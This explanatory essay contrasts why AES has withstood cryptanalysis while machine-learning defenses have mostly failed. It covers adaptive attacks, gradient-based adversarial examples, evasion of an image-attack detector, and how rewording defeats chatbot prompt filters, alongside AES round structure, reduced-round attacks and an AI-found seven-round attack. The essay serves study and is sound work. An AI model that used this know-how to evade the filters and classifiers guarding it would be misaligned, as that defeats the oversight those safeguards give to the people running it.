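# Why cryptography produced durable static defenses and machine-learning security did not

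## What is being compared: ciphers, learned defenses and adaptive attackers

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is an encryption algorithm that protects a large part of the world's stored and transmitted data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in November 2001, and nobody has publicly shown a practical attack on the full algorithm since. Machine-learning researchers have spent more than a decade building defenses such as classifiers that resist doctored images, detectors for malicious files, and filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. Most of the defenses they published failed soon after someone seriously tried to break them.

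AES is a static defense because its designers fixed and published it before the attacker chose an attack. NIST (2023) reissued the standard with editorial changes but left the algorithm unchanged, so an attacker today faces the same function as an attacker in 2001. In a learned defense, a trained model makes the protective decision. After release, the model is usually as fixed as AES, but static learned defenses have mostly failed, while AES has worked.

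### Ciphers and the chosen-plaintext game

A block cipher scrambles data in fixed-length blocks under the control of a key. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, and the key selects one permutation from the family. A permutation never maps two blocks to the same block, so anyone with the key can reverse it. AES works on 128-bit blocks and takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Even the shortest key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all is called brute force, and a cleverer attack is useful only if it takes less work. Cryptographers measure strength in bits of security, where k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k operations.

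The key is the only thing the defender hides. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public, and cryptographers have treated this as a ground rule ever since. The rule is practical because designs leak when people capture devices, take software apart or change employers. A leaked key can be replaced in a moment, instead of the years it can take to replace a design.

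"Secure" still needs a meaning, and cryptographers supply one with a security game, a formal contest that states what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. The chosen-plaintext game runs like this:

1. A referee, called the challenger, picks a random key and keeps it hidden.
2. The attacker submits any messages they like and receives the encryption of each.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the result.
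4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of those same two messages, and then guesses which one the challenger picked.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time, so security depends on how far an attacker's winning probability can rise above 1/2. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing can raise it by more than a negligible amount. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models, turns this into a test that a computer can score. Each attack plays 20 games and counts only if it wins at least 17, which guessing achieves about 0.1% of the time. The idea behind the game goes back to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the 1980s. Evans (2019) summarizes it in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a lecture course, as the requirement that someone holding an intercepted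 ciphertext should have no advantage over someone without it.

AES on its own is not secure in this game. It is deterministic, so an attacker in step 4 can ask for the encryption of the first message again and compare the two ciphertexts. That is one reason NIST requires users to run AES inside an approved mode of operation, a recipe for applying the cipher to whole messages. The modes that are secure in the chosen-plaintext game mix in a value that differs each time. The bare cipher is instead meant to be indistinguishable from a randomly drawn permutation to an attacker who doesn't have the key.

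### Classifiers, filters and the people who attack them

A classifier is a function that assigns labels such as "stop sign", "spam" or "malware" to inputs. Developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The rule for what makes an email spam is whatever ends up in the weights after training, since nobody writes one down.

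An adversarial example is an input designed to make such a model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small ε, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. The bound reflects the assumption that a change this small can't turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of anything else.

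Attackers usually find such inputs by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, bring the image back within the ε limit if it has gone outside, and repeat.

A prompt filter is a classifier that decides whether to block text going into or coming out of a language model. The ε limit makes little sense here, since an attacker can completely reword a request and still be asking for the same thing. Malware detection is a closer comparison. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an altered program has to keep its malicious behavior while evading the detector, and the size of the alteration may not matter.

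The comparison depends on what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the designers have completely specified the defense, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker is restricted only by the threat model, which is the designers' own statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

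Evans and two colleagues built a detector that runs a classifier on an image and on copies simplified by reducing the shades of grey or smoothing the pixels. It raises an alarm when the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2% of adversarial images with under 4% false alarms, as long as the attacker didn't know about the detector. Warren He and colleagues then wrote an attack to make the classifier err while keeping the change to the image small and the answers on the changed image and its simplified copies close together. With no hard cap on the size of the change, the attack found images that fooled the classifier without setting off the alarm, but none made from a 3 or an 8.

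The adaptive attacker is Kerckhoffs's attacker applied to machine learning, and Carlini and colleagues make the link explicit. They let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each use meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

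A model's weights would make a poor secret key. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who coauthored both of those papers, discussed the analogy in *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. Cryptographers spent decades designing algorithms that reveal nothing about the key even to an attacker who chooses the inputs, and he said it would be "wildly surprising" if a trained model had that property by accident. His own attack, which is closely related to a technique for breaking ciphers, recovered nearly all the weights of some networks, though only of small ones that accepted unrealistically precise inputs. Weights are also expensive to replace, because a new set requires another round of training.

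### What counts as a break

Cryptographers call a cipher broken long before anyone can read a message. Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* defines a break as any weakness that an attacker can exploit with less work than brute force. If brute force takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack that takes 2^110 is a break, even if it also needs 2^56 blocks of chosen text or an impractical amount of storage. Schneier calls the mildest such result a "certificational weakness", evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

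This is an academic break, an attack that takes less work than the designers claimed possible, whether or not anybody could run it. A practical break is an attack that somebody can run and that wins the security game. Carlini gave a rough scale of feasible computation in Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview from early 2025. A determined person can do 2^60 operations on their own machine, 2^70 takes a lot of work, and a nation could probably manage 2^80. Schneier's 2^110 attack would take about a billion times as many operations as the nation could manage.

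DES, the US standard before AES, provides an example of an academic break. Its key has 56 bits, so an attacker trying keys one by one expects to need about 2^55 attempts. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* presents the first published attack on the full cipher that takes less work. The attacker chooses pairs of messages with a known difference and tracks how the difference changes through the cipher. This improvement over trying every key counts as a break even though the attack requires many chosen messages.

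Machine-learning papers set a much lower bar than cryptography does. A good defense against adversarial images classifies perhaps 50% to 70% of them correctly, and researchers count this as real progress because an undefended model's accuracy can fall to about zero. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini said that an attacker facing a defense with 70% accuracy will probably succeed at least once in four tries. If the attempts are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. He also said that cryptographers would start looking for a replacement for AES-128 if an attack could break it in 2^127 operations, which is half as many as brute force needs but would still take far longer than the lifetime of the universe.

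Counting how many ciphers and classifiers have been "broken" understates the gap between the two fields, because a cipher may be counted as broken even though it still protects every message sent with it, and a classifier that lets through three attacks in ten may be counted as unbroken.

The two fields agree that an attack breaks a defense only if it succeeds under the threat model the defense's designers chose. Carlini and colleagues insist, for example, that if a paper claims robustness only to changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may be useful research but doesn't break the defense.

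### Carlini's puzzle

In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini, then at Google, compared the two fields. He first showed how far image generation had come since 2014 and how little the robustness of classifiers had improved over about the same period. He argued that the difficulty of defense can't be the whole explanation, because symmetric cryptography (the kind in which both parties share one key) is defense too. He said that within six years in that field, "AES is basically perfect", while more than six years into adversarial machine learning, "we can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads".

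Carlini thought researchers had become good at evaluating defenses properly when they tried. The result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified robustness means a mathematical proof that a model's answer cannot change within a stated set of input changes. In an earlier keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he went through defenses from six conferences between 2016 and 2018 and marked each group "broken", adding "mostly" or "some" in two cases. He then went back over four of them and noted what each failure had taught. This was progress of a kind, though the lessons were mainly about attacking.

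Six years is long enough for the AES competition, which ran from NIST's call for candidates in 1997 to the published standard in 2001, but too short for the development of the field. Carlini later supplied most of this correction himself. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he described decades of designing ciphers, breaking them and changing whichever piece had failed, and gave the length of this period as both 20 and 30 years. The modern literature on adversarial examples dates from about 2013. It is still younger than public research on ciphers was when AES appeared, so a comparison based on speed alone is unfair.

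Even after that correction, breaking ciphers and breaking learned defenses led to different results. AES came with written arguments that the main attack families of its day could not beat brute force. Carlini, by contrast, says he broke a learned defense from a top security conference in an hour or two by going down a list of known failures until he found the one that applied. He estimates that papers he coauthored have broken more image-classifier defenses than everyone else's papers combined. The evidence therefore depends heavily on him and his collaborators, but it also means that a small group of attackers broke these defenses.

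Comparing AES with learned defenses as a group favors cryptography, because AES is a single surviving winner and the group includes every entrant. Cryptography has had many failures too. Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates from four NIST competitions, including AES but not the other winners, and practical breaks are known for 47 of them, about a quarter. All but one of those 47 were eliminated in the first or second round. The real share may be higher, because many early losers received little scrutiny. A fair test would compare AES with the best learned defense, or failed ciphers with failed classifiers. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because most learned defenses have been broken, compared with about a quarter of the cryptographic candidates, and no learned defense has a record like that of AES.

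AES is also a primitive, a building block, whereas a prompt filter has to do a complete job. AES encrypts a love letter and a bomb recipe the same way, without having to tell them apart. Others must generate the keys, choose the mode, write the code and decide who may read what, and a mistake in one of those steps doesn't count as a failure of AES. Fluri and colleagues make the same distinction. When their AI models succeeded by exploiting a programming error in a scheme's reference code, they recorded a broken codebase rather than a broken primitive. A prompt filter must judge what a text means while still letting ordinary users through, and a failure at either task counts against the filter itself.

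Whatever gap remains has four possible explanations. The most obvious is computational hardness. Breaking a cipher may require solving a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, while fooling a classifier is an optimization problem that standard tools handle well. But no proof ties AES to any such hard problem, and confidence in it rests largely on the fact that skilled cryptanalysts have failed to break it. Another possible explanation is the key. A cipher's defender holds at least 128 random bits that the attacker lacks, whereas an attacker with a full copy of a classifier has everything the defender has. If the key explains the gap, giving a model a comparable secret should help a great deal.

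The third is exact definition. A computer can check who won the chosen-plaintext game, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Evans noted that anyone who could determine the true label of every altered input wouldn't need a trained classifier. He called the field "Pre-Shannon", a phrase he credited to Carlini, meaning that it resembles cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical footing in the 1940s. Yet the ε limit on image changes is exact, and attackers still broke defenses meant only to withstand changes within that limit.

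The last candidate explanation is public attack, the long cycle of breaking and repairing that produced AES. Machine-learning researchers publish their breaks too, so the cycle can't be enough unless the repairs accumulate. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that the same approach might eventually work for trained models, but he thought it would be harder because a model has to be useful first and robust second, while a cipher only has to be robust.

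## How AES resists cryptanalysis

AES gets its strength from repeating a weak operation many times. A single round hides very little, and an attacker with an ordinary laptop can recover the key of a five-round version. AES-128, which uses a 128-bit key, has 10 rounds, AES-192 has 12, and AES-256 has 14. No proof ties AES to a recognized hard problem. The case for its security rests on a mathematical argument against one important kind of attack, and on 25 years in which other kinds of attack have mostly broken only versions with a few rounds fewer than the full cipher.

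### One round, step by step

AES arranges its 128-bit block as a four-by-four grid of bytes. It first combines the block with key material by XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. It then processes the block in rounds of four steps each.

Byte substitution replaces each byte with its entry in a fixed 256-entry table called the S-box. The formula for the table treats the byte as an element of a number system with 256 elements, in which addition is XOR and every element except zero has a reciprocal. It takes the byte's reciprocal, then scrambles the bits with a fixed linear map and a constant. Byte substitution is the only nonlinear step in the round. Without it, every ciphertext bit would be an XOR of message bits and key bits, and an attacker who knew one or two messages could find the key by solving linear equations.

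The row shift rotates the four rows by zero, one, two and three positions, so the four bytes of any column end up in four different columns. Without this step, the columns would never interact, and AES would be four separate ciphers on 32-bit blocks, each small enough for an attacker to tabulate completely.

Column mixing multiplies each column by a fixed matrix, which makes every output byte depend on all four input bytes. The designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, chose the matrix so that if two versions of a column differ, the number of differing bytes before mixing plus the number after is at least five. Changing one input byte therefore always changes all four output bytes.

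Key addition XORs the block with a round key. A public procedure called the key schedule derives the round keys from the main key. Key addition is the only step that uses secret information. The other three steps are public and reversible, so without key addition anyone could run the cipher backwards.

Together, the steps spread changes quickly. Altering one byte of the message changes one column after the first round and can change all 16 bytes after the second. The last round omits column mixing because no S-box would follow it, so an attacker could undo it.

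### Why differential attacks fail

The natural way to attack AES is the differential method that Biham and Shamir used on DES. An attacker predicts a trail, which is the exact difference between two messages after every round, and encrypts pairs of messages until one pair follows it.

The row shift and column mixing are linear, so an attacker can predict exactly how they change the difference between two messages. Key addition leaves the difference unchanged because the same round key is added to both messages and cancels. Only the S-boxes introduce uncertainty, and only at positions where the two messages differ. Cryptographers call an S-box at such a position active.

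*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, a July 2026 paper by Nasr and Carlini of the AI company Anthropic, gives the distribution of output differences for a single active S-box. For any input difference, 129 of the 256 output differences never occur, 126 occur for two of the 256 possible input bytes, and one occurs for four. The attacker's best prediction of the output difference is therefore right with probability 4/256, or 2^-6.

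The designers' bound says that any trail over four rounds passes through at least 25 active S-boxes. The argument counts differing bytes around the column mixing:

1. Consider the mixing in round 1. Every column in which the messages differ has at least five differing bytes, counting before and after. Those before came out of active S-boxes in round 1, and those after go into active S-boxes in round 2. Rounds 1 and 2 therefore have at least five active S-boxes for every differing column in round 1's mixing.
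2. In the same way, rounds 3 and 4 have at least five for every differing column in round 3's mixing.
3. Now pick one differing column in round 2's mixing. It also has at least five differing bytes, before and after. The row shift collected the bytes before from different columns of round 1, and the next row shift will send the bytes after to different columns of round 3. The mixings of rounds 1 and 3 therefore have at least five differing columns between them.
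4. Five columns with five active S-boxes each make 25.

If the S-boxes behave independently, a pair follows a four-round trail with probability at most (2^-6)^25 = 2^-150. Encrypting all 2^128 possible blocks would give the attacker only 2^127 pairs with any given difference, and so at most about a one in eight million chance of seeing even one pair follow the trail. Full AES-128 has ten rounds, which leaves a comfortable margin.

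The 2^-150 bound applies to one trail at a time, although many trails can share the same beginning and end, and its assumption of independence is a simplification. More importantly, it covers only attackers who predict exact differences. The best attacks on seven rounds use pairs in which the number of differing bytes goes 1, 4, 16, 4, 1. The first four numbers add up to 25, so this pattern exactly meets the designers' minimum. But the attackers predict only which bytes differ and accept any differences in those bytes, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

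### Attacks on shortened versions

Analysts attack versions of AES with fewer rounds because a failed attack on all ten rounds doesn't show how many the cipher needed to resist it. They can measure progress on these reduced versions. The difference between the most rounds they can break and the number used in practice is the security margin.

The table's figures for five to seven rounds are for the best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the attacks on eight and ten rounds in 2011.

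| Rounds of AES-128 | Time of the attack | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2^16 | Yes |
| 6 | about 2^40 | Yes |
| 7 | about 2^99 | No |
| 8 | about 2^125.3 | No |
| 10 (full) | about 2^126.1 | No |

The work needed to attack AES rises very unevenly with the number of rounds. Going from five rounds to six multiplies it by about 16 million, and going from six to seven multiplies it by a further 2^59, or about 6 × 10^17. Each additional round adds only roughly a tenth to the defender's computing time. This disparity explains much of why a cipher can include extra rounds as a safety margin.

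Analysts keep working on reduced-round versions of AES that they can already break. *Polytopic Sieving* (Kölbl, 2026), a September preprint, reduces the number of messages needed for a practical attack on four rounds to the lowest known. The record for seven rounds comes from one family of attacks that several teams have improved since 2008.

This family of attacks starts with 256 messages that are identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value. Taking one byte of each result after four rounds gives a sequence of 256 bytes. A random function could produce any of 2^2048 such sequences, but Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed that in AES 25 bytes of internal state determine the sequence, so at most 2^200 can occur. The attacker lists these in a table ahead of time. To attack seven rounds, they guess enough key bytes to undo the outer rounds, compute the sequence for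 the middle four and look it up. A wrong guess almost never matches an entry in the table.

A table of 2^200 entries is useless against AES-128, because building it takes far more work than brute force. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir cut the table to 2^127 entries by using pairs of messages with a special difference. They also ignored the order of the sequence, which made one of the guesses unnecessary, and brought the whole attack to 2^116. In 2013 *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, reduced the time, data and memory to below 2^100 each and extended the attack to eight rounds of AES-192 and AES-256. Other teams later reached nine rounds of AES-192 and ten of AES-256, so the larger versions also keep margins of three and four rounds, respectively.

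### Attacks on all the rounds

The 2011 attack on full AES-128 still has to consider every key. It arranges the keys into groups, called bicliques, that share most of their computation, so testing each key takes only about a quarter of the computation of a full encryption. The attacker also needs about 2^88 messages of their own choosing. The total work is equivalent to 2^126.1 encryptions, which would take a billion processors, each performing a billion encryptions a second, about 3 trillion years, compared with about 11 trillion years for brute force over all the keys.

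This attack is an academic break of the full cipher, but cryptographers have known about it for well over a decade and have not replaced AES because of it. That history doesn't fit Carlini's remark to Cognitive Revolution that they would start looking for a replacement if an attack took 2^127 operations, since this one takes slightly fewer. Cryptographers seem to care less about whether an attack beats brute force than about whether its method could lead to much larger savings, and sharing work between keys offers no obvious way to achieve them.

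Attacks on AES-256 published in 2009 appear much more serious in theory. Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich showed how to recover the key with about 2^99.5 time and data, compared with 2^256 time for brute force. Their attacker receives encryptions under four different keys and knows how those keys are related. The argument based on 25 active S-boxes no longer holds in this setting, because it assumes that both messages are encrypted with the same round key, which cancels out when they are compared. With related keys, key addition introduces new differences, and the attacker can choose them to cancel differences in the data. This is possible over all 14 rounds because AES-256's key schedule mixes the key slowly.

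The related-key attack on AES-256 doesn't threaten ordinary encryption, because an attacker never gets related keys from a system that draws each key at random. It does matter to anyone who builds something else from AES-256, such as a hash function in which the attacker may control the key input. AES-256 is also weaker than AES-128 against this one kind of attacker, despite its longer key.

### Anthropic's attack on seven rounds

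Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. The attack improves on the 2013 one by removing one guess.

In the older attack, one S-box and one unknown key byte separate the attacker's data from the table, so the attacker tries all 256 values of that byte for every candidate. Nasr and Carlini describe a way to avoid this search, which the model named the "Möbius Bridge". It relies on the reciprocal inside the S-box.

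Let a be the byte at the matching point for a reference message, and let aᵢ be the byte at that point for another message i. The table contains information about the differences dᵢ = a ⊕ aᵢ, where ⊕ is XOR. The attacker sees only vᵢ = S(aᵢ) ⊕ κ, where S is the S-box and κ is the unknown key byte.

1. XORing the reference value v₀ with vᵢ cancels κ, along with the constant in the S-box.
2. Undoing the S-box's linear map, which is public, leaves 1/a ⊕ 1/aᵢ.
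3. Taking the reciprocal of that and rearranging gives gᵢ = a²/dᵢ ⊕ a.

The attacker can compute every gᵢ without knowing κ. The 255 resulting values are the reciprocals of the table's differences, all multiplied and shifted by the same two numbers. The attacker doesn't know a, but a fingerprint that doesn't depend on scale, shift or order will be the same for both sets. One such fingerprint XORs the values in pairs to remove the shift, sums powers of the results over all pairs to remove the order, and takes ratios in which the scale cancels.

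Dropping the guess reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 256, from 2^96 to 2^88, but computing the fingerprint naively takes about 2^19 table lookups per candidate, against 1,280 in the 2013 attack, which would cancel the gain. The model found shortcuts that cut this to 1,690 lookups and then to about 390. Depending on which shortcuts are counted, the attack takes 2^91.4 or 2^89.3 encryptions instead of 2^99, hence Anthropic's claim of a 200- to 800-fold speedup. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main pieces of both attacks on a real processor. By that measure, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the published one. It is about 115 times faster when the old attack gets the same optimizations, which is the fairest estimate of what the new idea contributes.

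The attacker still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, an online walkthrough of the result, calculates that sending this much data at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. If each plaintext counts as a unit of work, the attack takes no less work than before. Nasr and Carlini therefore give a second version that balances time, data and memory at about 2^96.3 each. The best earlier balance was 2^99, six or seven times as high.

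The trick also doesn't extend to the other guesses, because every other unknown byte passes through column mixing at least once before the matching point, and mixing four bytes together destroys the simple relation between the two sides. The reciprocal gave the attackers an opening, but Daemen and Rijmen had good reasons for using it. It provides the 2^-6 limit on differences, and its simple formula leaves little room for suspicion that they hid a weakness in the table.

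#### What the researchers could check

Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 steps, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in parts. The algebra behind the fingerprint is short enough to check by hand. They ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried, although brute force would have been quicker. On real seven-round AES-128, they recovered 50 keys out of 50 with two shortcuts. They built only the table entry that should match, instead of the roughly 2^88 entries an attacker would need, and they used the key to find the rare pair of messages the attack depends on.

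The attack could still be slower than estimated if wrong guesses match the table more often than expected, because the attacker would spend extra time discarding them. In a test of all 2^32 values of four key bytes for one real key, only the correct value produced the right fingerprint. There is also a computer-checked proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, but it covers a longer fingerprint than the one the attack stores. It also assumes that wrong guesses yield uniformly random values, as earlier attacks in the family do. The evidence that the attack works is good, but the exact speedup remains an estimate.

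Finding the attack took less human effort than checking it. Early runs ended with the conclusion that AES had nothing easy left to find. A researcher told the model to keep looking for new ideas, and it produced the central one after three days and a handful of short prompts that contained no mathematics. Anthropic puts the cost at roughly $100,000 in model usage. Two researchers, neither a specialist in cryptography, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the result was right. The cost and degree of autonomy are Anthropic's claims about its own product, though it published the code and the model's reasoning at the key step. Several researchers who had developed the earlier attacks, including Derbez, Jean, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, commented on a draft.

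#### How cryptographers received it

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considered the result real but small progress, because it improved on work from 2013 by only a constant factor and had no practical consequences. He doubted that anyone could tell how much of the speedup would remain in a real run. The processor timings partly resolve that doubt, since they show at least a hundredfold gain in the parts that account for most of the computation. Green also thought that ciphers like AES would resist AI systems fairly well, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. He thought serious progress would take new techniques, and he hadn't yet seen a model produce any that were good enough.

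In *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Callas (2026) called Anthropic's finding "a real result, but it's not a big deal". He added that it wouldn't have been publishable if a human had done it, which looks too harsh. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, also use the reciprocal in the S-box to reduce the time and memory of the same 2013 attack. They submitted their preprint the day after Anthropic's announcement, so they had almost certainly been working on it independently. These four professional cryptographers evidently thought the idea was worth a paper, and they wrote that, surprisingly, nobody had examined its usefulness for this kind of attack. They also state that their results don't threaten full AES.

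Some of the same team's other results may be better evidence of what AI can do to ciphers. LEA is a cipher for low-power devices, with 24 rounds in its 128-bit version. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one that uses fewer than 2^30 messages and takes from under an hour to a few hours on a desktop computer. Anyone with the code can check this by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the AES competition, where earlier attacks needed more than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic announced both attacks before releasing the details, and it was still working out why some LEA keys were harder to recover than others.

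Neither attack comes near the full cipher. But the LEA result shows how quickly an attack on a shortened version can go from impossible to routine. Counting rounds misses this change, because the number of rounds attacked was 13 both before and after. For AES, the equivalent would be a seven-round attack that someone could run, and the 2026 attack is still very far from that.

### Quantum search

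A quantum computer could search for an AES key faster than an ordinary computer could. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that locates one item among N possibilities in about √N steps. For AES-128, that means about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. Well-equipped attackers can already perform 2^64 operations on ordinary computers, but Grover's steps would have to run on a quantum computer.

The steps aren't comparable, however, because each quantum step includes a complete AES encryption on a quantum computer, and these steps have to run one after another. Even at one step every microsecond, which is very optimistic, a machine would need about 460,000 years. Adding machines helps much less than in an ordinary search, because a hundred quantum computers sharing the job finish only ten times sooner. Finishing in ten years would take about two billion of them.

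Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in substantially fewer steps than Grover's, so a much faster attack would have to exploit the internal structure of AES. Users who want a larger security margin can switch to AES-256, for which Grover's search needs about 2^128 steps.

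## What a hardness assumption guarantees and how it can fail

Cryptographers trust AES because attacks on it have failed. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Its security depends on the difficulty of more general mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers. A hardness assumption is the unproven claim that no feasible algorithm solves such a problem. Between October and early December 2026, AI companies announced results that weakened or refuted several assumptions about hard problems. None of these results threatens a key size that current standards recommend.

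### How the attacker's costs grow

RSA, a public-key system from 1977, publishes the product of two secret primes. Multiplying primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. In a small example from the Hindustan Times, checking that 1,009 × 7,919 is 7,990,271 takes much less work than finding those two factors. Current RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits.

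The length of the key is RSA's security parameter, the number that users raise to make the system harder to break. A longer key also slows down the users, so security depends on how much faster the attacker's work grows than theirs. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes decryption about eight times slower with ordinary arithmetic. The usual formula for the running time of the best known attack, the General Number Field Sieve, gives about 2^87 steps for 1,024 bits and 2^117 for 2,048, which is about a billion times as much work. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

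In September 2026, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to help factor an 896-bit challenge number. The computation took about ten days on thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit key would take about 30 billion times as much work.

Asymptotic security describes how the users' and attackers' work grows with the security parameter n. The users' work can grow at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^3. Any attacker whose work also grows polynomially must have an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c, which is the exact meaning of "negligible" in the chosen-plaintext game. Concrete security is the number of operations an attack takes at the parameter sizes people use.

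A scheme can lose its asymptotic security and remain safe in practice. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes an imaginary algorithm that factors an n-bit number in n^10 steps. This polynomial-time algorithm would break RSA asymptotically, but factoring a 2,048-bit key would still take 1.3 × 10^33 steps, or about 41 million years on a machine performing 10^18 steps a second.

### Turning an attack into a solution

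A reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve the problem its security depends on. One example uses learning with errors (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers is based on LWE.

The learning with errors (LWE) problem uses a prime number q and a secret list s of n numbers, each between 0 and q − 1. An LWE sample is a random list a together with the number b = a·s + e, where a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by q. If q is 17, s is (3, 5) and a is (2, 7), then a·s is 6 + 35 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. An error of 1 makes b equal to 8.

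Without the errors, anyone could find s from about n samples by solving linear equations. With them, solving the equations this way also combines the errors, which soon grow too large for s to be recovered. The search version of LWE is the problem of finding s, while the decision version is only to determine whether a batch of pairs consists of LWE samples or random numbers.

Regev built an encryption scheme from this problem. The public key is a batch of samples and the private key is s. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds up a random subset of the samples, then adds about q/2 to the b part if the bit is 1. The owner of the private key subtracts a·s from the b part, which leaves a small accumulated error if the bit is 0 and a number near q/2 if it is 1.

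Now suppose that somebody has a program that wins the chosen-plaintext game against this scheme 60% of the time. They can use it to solve LWE:

1. Take a batch of pairs that are either all LWE samples or all random. Give the batch to the program as a public key, encrypt a random bit with it, and let the program guess the bit.
2. If the pairs are LWE samples, this is the real game, and the program guesses correctly 60% of the time.
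3. If the pairs are random, the sum of a random subset is almost perfectly random too, provided the batch is large enough. The ciphertext then contains practically no information about the bit, and the program is right only half the time.
4. Repeat this with a few thousand fresh batches. The share of correct guesses reveals which kind of pairs they are, which solves the decision version.
5. To find the secret itself, guess a value g for the first entry of s. In each sample, add a random number r to the first entry of a, and add r × g to b. A correct guess leaves valid LWE samples, and a wrong one makes b random. Step 4 tells the two cases apart. There are at most q values to try for each of the n entries.

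If LWE is hard, no trick with the subsets or the rounding can break the encryption. This holds for every possible attacker, including those who use methods nobody has thought of. The bound on differential trails in AES covers a much narrower range of attacks.

The reduction weakens the guarantee somewhat. With n = 512 and q = 3,329, the solver may need about 1.7 million guesses and perhaps 4,000 games for each, or about 2^33 games in total. If solving LWE at this size takes 2^140 steps, the proof guarantees only that each run of the attack takes about 2^107 steps. Designers often avoid the loss in step 5 by assuming directly that the decision version of LWE is hard.

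### AES is its own assumption

Cryptographers assume that AES with a random key is indistinguishable from a random permutation. No known reduction shows that breaking AES would require solving a famous mathematical problem. Cryptographers have proved that some modes of operation are secure in the chosen-plaintext game if the underlying cipher behaves like a random permutation. If AES doesn't, those proofs don't guarantee that the modes are secure when used with AES.

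Known public-key systems rely on mathematical structure that attackers can try to exploit. A public key has to let strangers encrypt, and in principle it contains enough information to work out the private key. Its owner therefore needs a hidden shortcut that nobody else can find. Designers build this shortcut from structures such as prime factors or lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. AES doesn't need one, because two people who share a key can both undo every step, however messy, so its designers can focus on scrambling data thoroughly.

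Nobody has proved that factoring or LWE is hard, or that any efficient cipher is secure. Anyone can quickly check a proposed pair of factors, or test a proposed AES key on a few known messages. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast solution. If every such problem does, factoring is easy and every public-key scheme has a polynomial-time attack, so a proof that factoring is hard would also prove that P and NP differ. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, and a cryptographer needs nearly every randomly generated key to be hard to break.

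Claude Shannon proved that the one-time pad is secure without any hardness assumption. It combines a message with a random key of the same length, and even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message except its length. But the users must share a secret key as long as all their messages combined, and never use any part of it twice. Practical ciphers use short keys and therefore lack this proof.

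### Forging RSA signatures without factoring

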